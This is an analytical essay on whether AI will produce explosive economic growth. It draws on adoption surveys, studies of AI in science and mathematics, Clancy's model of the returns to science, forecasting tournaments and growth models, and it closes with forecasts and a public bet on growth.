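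By late 2026, AI adoption in the United States had been quick and broad. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 3.7% of businesses told the Census Bureau in September 2023 that they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By late 2025 the figure was about 10%. The Bureau then widened its question to cover any business function. On the new measure, use rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Large firms are much more likely to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charts Census figures of 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8% for those with 20 to 49.

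The share of health care and social assistance businesses using AI rose from 18.1% to 27.6% over the same eleven months, faster than the average. This is awkward for Clancy, who should expect health care to lag because it is among the most heavily regulated parts of the economy.

But the Census question counts a clinic that drafts letters with a chatbot the same as one that has reorganised its work around AI. Other surveys suggest that most use is light. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). They found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three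 years, or about half a per cent a year.

The benefits are also concentrated. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 38,375 American adults from the summer of 2026, in which 55% of workers did not use AI regularly. The 9% who said it saved them eight or more hours a week accounted for over half of all the hours saved.

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI has so far had only a small effect on aggregate productivity growth in the United States. Their Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, mostly uses evidence up to June. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they think the causes mostly predate generative AI. They expect larger effects later and think most of the labour-market transition is still ahead.

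Clancy can fairly say that the frictions are visible, but they are weaker evidence than they look because every new general-purpose technology meets them at first. The IMF (2025) notes that firms had to find new ways of working before steam, electricity and computing raised productivity, and suggests that AI may do so sooner. Besiroglu could add that today's tools require firms to reorganise because they cannot yet do a whole job. An AI that could do a worker's entire job might fit into a firm much as a new employee does. Clancy's forecast is about that kind of AI, so current adoption figures are only a rough guide to how firms would receive it.

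### Scientific teams

Clancy's other sign was a fall in the size of scientific teams. The number of authors on papers has been rising because science is getting harder and needs more specialists. If AI took over a growing share of the work, scientists would need fewer co-authors. He thought this sign was less useful than broad adoption because it depends on the peculiarities of science.

It is also hard to check, because the main 2026 studies of AI in science concentrate on tasks, time and output. Even if teams had begun to shrink, author counts would show it late, since papers often report work that began several years before publication. But the studies do give some idea of whether AI can yet replace a co-author.

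Scientists have taken up AI. *Issues in Science and Technology* (2026) cites a global survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools in 2025, up from 37% a year earlier. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week. A scientist who can now do 40 hours of work in 33, and who spends the saved time on more research, would produce about a fifth more.

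Even this may be generous. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the researchers recruited their sample through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Of the scientists who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking the AI's output. About 44% of the whole sample said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. This fits Clancy's task model, which predicts that when one step becomes faster, work piles up at the next.

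Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports an experiment that supports the same conclusion. The company gave 400 randomly chosen social scientists, none of whom had previously adopted a coding agent, two months of free access to its own, Claude Code. After six months they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. A social science paper can take years, so the extra projects may still lead to extra papers. The access also changed habits only moderately, with 42% of the group using AI for data analysis compared with 35% of the controls.

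Smaller teams would not by themselves show that science was advancing faster. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI tools can help individual scientists while narrowing science as a whole. A lone researcher with an AI might publish as much as a team of five once did without the field advancing any faster.

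### What the results in mathematics show

AI has advanced fastest in mathematics. Carollo and colleagues cite the recent "apparent resolution" of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, as a sign that AI is already speeding up research. Biologists and chemists have seen nothing comparable. Codreanu told Hall that one reason is that people can check a proof against formal rules, but they have to make a protein and test it in a living system to check its predicted function.

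This is close to what Clancy said in 2023, when he allowed that sectors without serious obstacles might make explosive progress. Mathematical proofs, for example, don't require patients, rare materials or building permits. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which draws on 207,000 research sessions, finds a similar divide. Researchers hardly used Claude for the tasks that AI was least able to do, which included most physical work. In the report's scenarios, current AI could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science, and automating every non-physical step could raise it by up to 15 or 16 times. Its lead authors, who include the economist Benjamin Jones, do not present these figures as forecasts. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026) summarises the main results in Korean.

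Clancy's theory risks explaining too much, because he could account for any outcome by saying that a sector had few frictions if it advanced quickly and many if it didn't. He avoids this problem because he listed the obstacles in advance, and mathematics has almost none of them.

The results do weaken a different part of his case. He had suspected that intelligence was "too weak a light" to remake the world, and that the last few per cent of tasks would be unusually hard to automate. Finding an original proof looked like one of those tasks, and AI can now do it. This should make anyone expect AGI sooner. It is weaker evidence about what happens afterwards, and Clancy's 10 to 20% estimate already assumes AGI. A similar run of successes in drug development, where the speed of progress depends on patients, trials and regulators, would be much stronger evidence against him.

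## Clancy's report on the returns to science and his 2026 essay on disagreement

Clancy has twice drawn on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. He used its forecasts in a report on whether faster science is worth the dangers it may bring. In a 2026 essay, he used the participants' failure to reach agreement to explain why people who debate AI and growth so rarely change their minds.

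The tournament had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly about the near future. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the rest were experts in fields that bear on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). Those fields included AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change.

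Participants gave probabilities for dozens of events, some as distant as 2100. They first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams and revised their numbers. The organisers couldn't yet check forecasts about 2100, so they also rewarded people for predicting what the other group would say, reasoning that this would require them to understand the other side's best arguments.

### What a dollar of research is worth

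Two Open Philanthropy reports on the value of research are easy to confuse. Tom Davidson wrote *Social Returns to Productivity Growth* in 2022. Clancy published *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* in 2023 and revised it in 2024.

Davidson drew heavily on a method that Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers published in 2020. To illustrate with round numbers, suppose research costs 2.5% of GDP a year and produces 2% growth. If all research stopped for one year, income would be 2% lower in every later year. At a discount rate of 5%, that permanent loss is worth 2% ÷ 5%, or 40% of one year's GDP, which is 16 times the cost of the research.

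In *Report on Social Returns to Productivity Growth* (2022), Davidson asks how much a little extra research today would raise future incomes if the amount of later research stayed the same. He then converts the extra income into welfare, using a unit, 1x, equal to the value of giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. He estimates that a dollar of average research is worth 45x, so $20 billion of research does as much good as raising the incomes of 180 million people by 10% for a year. Open Philanthropy's bar for grants in global health and wellbeing was roughly 1,000x. Research therefore looked like a good use of money but fell well below the funder's bar, although Davidson thought the best projects might do far better. He said his estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

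Davidson left out any harm that research might do and assumed that the returns to research would continue at historical rates. The returns would be much higher if research hastened a technology that drastically sped up further research, as advanced AI might. But he thought this would strengthen the case for spending money on addressing that technology's risks rather than on developing it sooner.

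### Adding the possibility of harm

The model in Clancy's report starts with the benefits of science to income and health, which he projects from historical trends. It then includes the harm science may do by eventually giving bad actors new biological capabilities that cause more frequent and deadlier pandemics. Faster science brings both the benefits and the danger sooner. Clancy based his estimates of the danger on both groups' forecasts of such pandemics in the tournament.

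The expected returns to science are strongly positive if Clancy leaves out the remote possibility that the new capabilities end advanced civilisation. Once he includes it, the answer depends on how much the long-run future is worth and whose forecasts he uses.

The reason is clear from a simplified version of the comparison. Let *B* be the benefit of having a year's worth of science sooner, *p* the extra chance that this ends civilisation, and *V* the value of the future that people would lose. Speeding up science is worthwhile only if

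B > p × V.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *B* is worth a tenth of a year of the world's present welfare. If *p* is one in a million, faster science is worthwhile unless the future is worth more than 100,000 such years. If *p* is one in 10,000, the limit falls to 1,000 years. Someone who values the future at 10,000 such years would speed science up in the first case and slow it down in the second.

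The domain experts gave higher probabilities of extinction than the superforecasters did. Anyone who believes the experts and cares a great deal about the distant future has reason to doubt that faster science is good. The superforecasters' estimates are much more favourable to faster science. People who care mainly about the next few generations can ignore the dispute, because their *V* is too small for either group's *p* to matter much.

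Clancy calls this work separate from his view of explosive growth, and the model does not rely on that view. But his conclusion depended on which of two well-informed groups to believe, and after months neither had persuaded the other.

### Why the two sides do not converge

Clancy returned to the problem in *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?*, published by *Asterisk* on 20 August 2026. The essay carries the magazine's name, but its author identifies himself as a sceptic who took part in the magazine's 2023 dialogue on explosive growth, and the sceptic in that dialogue was Clancy. He begins with the economist Tom Cunningham's collection of forecasts. Almost all economists expect AI to add less than 3 percentage points a year to growth, while "technologists", Clancy's word for people close to the AI industry, expect it to add much more, in some cases as much as 30 points.

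Participants in the tournament had split in a similar way four years earlier. For one question, they estimated the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. This threshold is easier to meet than explosive growth, which has to last a decade, and the question was not conditional on AGI.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
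| Superforecasters | 5% | 2.5% |
| AI experts | 25% | 25% |

The experts' median was five times the superforecasters' at first and ten times after months of discussion, though Clancy's essay gives the final ratio as 12. Clancy falls between the two groups. If we use Besiroglu's probability of AGI, Clancy's forecast for the century is 8 to 16%. That is at least three times the superforecasters' final figure, even though his forecast is for a harder test.

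Perhaps the participants had too many questions to study any of them properly, so the institute ran a follow-up with 22 people who disagreed about AI. They each spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise the other side's arguments in a way the other side accepted. Their forecasts still did not converge. This study was mainly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe, so it is only indirect evidence about growth.

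Clancy's explanation is "Our arguments are weak." People start with a prior, the probability they give a claim before seeing the evidence, and should move from it only as far as the evidence justifies. The arithmetic of updating supports him. A probability of 2.5% means odds of 1 to 39, and 25% means odds of 1 to 3. Suppose both groups hear an argument that should double their odds of fast growth. The superforecasters should move from 2.5% to about 5%, and the experts from 25% to 40%. Both groups have responded rationally, but they are now further apart in percentage points. To bring the superforecasters to 25%, the argument would have to multiply their odds by 13.

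Clancy concedes that the explanation is partly circular, because if strength is measured by persuasion, an argument that changes no minds is weak by definition. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two perfectly rational people who share a prior cannot knowingly disagree. Lasting disagreement can therefore come from different priors or from people updating badly. The failure to converge in the tournament is consistent with both, so Clancy turns to the arguments themselves, beginning with the economic models.

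### One model, many futures

His main example is a 2026 paper by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, *Past Automation and Future A.I.* In their model, machines take over a growing share of the tasks in the economy, including finding new ideas. Jones and Tonetti call the tasks "weak links" because the slowest ones hold back the rest. They fit the model to several decades of past automation and then run it forward under different assumptions about AI. Growth passes 20% and heads towards infinity in some runs, but stays close to its usual rate in others.

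The headline results are cautious. Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites two of them: output 4% higher by 2040, and a growth explosion that might become detectable after 2100. An extra 4% over 14 years is less than 0.3% a year.

Coey thinks the model describes past automation well but is unlikely to persuade anyone who expects AI to be different. Its formula for the flow of new ideas has the same form as in the semi-endogenous growth model. One exponent, λ, measures how well extra research effort turns into ideas, and another, φ, measures how much existing ideas help or hinder the search for new ones. Jones and Tonetti base their values for both on the past. Coey suggests that AI might raise λ by directing research better and φ by helping scientists find and combine earlier work.

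Such changes would have to be very large to produce explosive growth by themselves. With λ at 1, φ at −2 and research effort growing by 3% a year, ideas grow by 1% a year. Raising φ to −1 increases this to 1.5%. Growth of 10% would require raising φ to 0.7, so that existing ideas made new ones much easier to find instead of harder.

Two of Coey's other objections matter more. In the model, each new idea raises productivity across all tasks, whereas real firms would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest. The model also has no separate category for ideas that improve AI, so it cannot represent AI systems that speed up their own development. Coey would also add digital workers as a separate input. That might change less than it seems, because capital can already replace people within an automated task. Digital workers would speed up growth mainly by taking over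 the remaining tasks sooner, and the two sides disagree about how soon they could do so. Coey admits that it is far easier to suggest extensions than to build them.

GATE, Epoch AI's model of automation, gives nearly the opposite result. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in the model can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires automating 50 to 70% of tasks. The result surprised Epoch's researchers. Growth in the model also depends on how fast automation proceeds. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for partial automation implies that, with an elasticity of substitution of one half, unlimited machine work on 30% of tasks about doubles output. That is enough for roughly four years of 20% growth, after which sustaining that rate requires more automation.

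Jones himself does not think his model rules out faster growth. In a 2026 article for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, he writes that growth might exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. He says both a large acceleration and business as usual are possible over the next 25 to 30 years. After finishing the article, he took leave from Stanford to work for the AI company Anthropic, starting on 30 June 2026.

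These models narrow the dispute to the speed of automation and the elasticity of substitution, but they cannot determine either value for a technology that does not yet exist. Readers who think AI will resemble earlier automation will choose the values that Jones and Tonetti took from the past, while those who disagree can reasonably reject them. To that extent, Clancy is right that the models leave people with the views they started with.

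### Where the priors come from

Clancy thinks people's starting beliefs come from "a lifetime of evidence", almost none of it directly about AI. His own reading of economic history is an example. In *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, Clancy (2026) reports that British income per person grew by about 0.07% a year from 1252 to 1652 and by about 1.02% a year from 1850 to 1913.

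As Benjamin Jones objected to Davidson, such a record supports very different expectations. Another fifteenfold rise would take today's 2% growth to about 30%, while a rise of the same number of percentage points would take it only to about 3%. Clancy uses a third measure, which compares the rise in average growth with the usual size of its year-to-year swings. By that measure, a speed-up of the same size today would take growth in the richest economies to about 2.8%.

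Clancy can use his measure to answer people who cite the fifteenfold rise as though it were the only way to describe what happened. The measure is weaker as a forecast, because it is hard to see why the unreliability of medieval harvests should determine how far AI can raise growth. People can also argue about which of the three measures to use, so priors are more open to discussion than the essay's explanation may suggest.

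### How the forecasts turned out

The tournament's questions about 2100 can't be scored yet, but 38 of its shorter-term questions had answers by mid-2025. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute finds that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. But both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Language models scored much higher than participants had predicted on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading long texts (QuALITY).

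In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters had again underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. He says that he underestimated progress too.

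This evidence should change people's estimates, including those of people who found every argument unconvincing in 2022. The habits that make superforecasters accurate elsewhere, such as expecting most things to change slowly, worked badly for AI. If their outlook made the actual progress only a third as likely as the experts' outlook did, and that counted in full towards the question on growth, a superforecaster who answered 2.5% should raise that to about 7%.

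The forecasting errors should not count in full, because these questions, like the recent results in mathematics, tested AI's progress and not its effect on the economy. They therefore weaken the superforecasters' 2.5% much more than they weaken Clancy's estimate, which already assumes AGI.

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) offers a more hopeful account of the dispute. It traces the gap between forecasts, which range from 0.1% to 30% of extra growth a year, to three specific assumptions, and argues that people can already test the predictions that follow from each. Clancy can accept much of this. He said in 2024 that rapid adoption of AI across many sectors would change his mind, and his complaint is that arguments are a poor substitute for such observations.

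Some economists have also changed their views, or at least become less sure. In July 2026 more than 200 of them, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. Fortune (2026) quotes one of the statement's organisers, Anton Korinek, who had reviewed the Open Philanthropy work on growth. The signatories warned about what could happen but gave no probability, so someone who shares Clancy's estimate could have signed the statement.

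### Forecasts for the next 15 years

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. They still think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and regard 4 to 5% as a much more reasonable baseline. They say they are not making a forecast, and they leave open what happens later in the century.

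They advise people to first estimate how much richer the world will be in 15 years and then work out the growth rate. Many people would consider a doubling of income an enormous change, but it requires growth of only 4.7% a year. At 16.6%, income rises tenfold in 15 years and a hundredfold in 30.

Moll and Imas agree that standard theory allows explosive growth. When machines can replace workers, a shortage of workers no longer limits what capital can produce. In the simplest case, output is proportional to capital, and capital grows each year by what society reinvests minus what wears out. If each dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year, people reinvest 30% of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year, then the economy grows by 10% a year (0.5 × 30% − 5%) without any new inventions.

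They argue that double-digit growth in practice requires five things to be true together:

- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People go on spending heavily on whatever machines produce, rather than on goods that still need human contact or scarce materials.
- Someone can afford to buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI does not cause cyber incidents that destroy a lot of economic value.
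- AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively.

If each of the five conditions had a 70% chance of holding and they were independent, all five would hold only 17% of the time. But they are probably linked, as Clancy's obstacles are, and the last may not be necessary, since Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation about the cost of AI workers reached 30% growth without relying on new ideas. The second condition is the hardest to dismiss, because it would limit growth even if AI could do almost everything.

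Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects AI to have a much larger effect and has said it could push growth to about 10 to 15% a year. His company's scenarios cover a wider range. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) lists them as 2.4% growth a year ("modest"), 5.4% ("substantial") and 15.4% ("extreme", with 12% unemployment). The table converts each rate into a level, as Moll and Imas advise.

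| Forecast or scenario | Annual growth | Output after 15 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, "modest" | 2.4% | 1.4 times today's |
| Moll and Imas, baseline | 4 to 5% | 1.8 to 2.1 times |
| Anthropic, "substantial" | 5.4% | 2.2 times |
| Amodei | 10 to 15% | 4.2 to 8.1 times |
| Anthropic, "extreme" | 15.4% | 8.6 times |

Even the fastest of these rates is below the 20% a year that Clancy and Besiroglu debated. If growth reached Amodei's range, it would be extraordinary by any historical standard, but Clancy could still be right to doubt explosive growth.

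Moll has bet on his view. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho win unless American output per person exceeds its previous peak by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. They have staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. At those odds, MacAskill's side can expect to profit only if the chance of such a year is above 20%.
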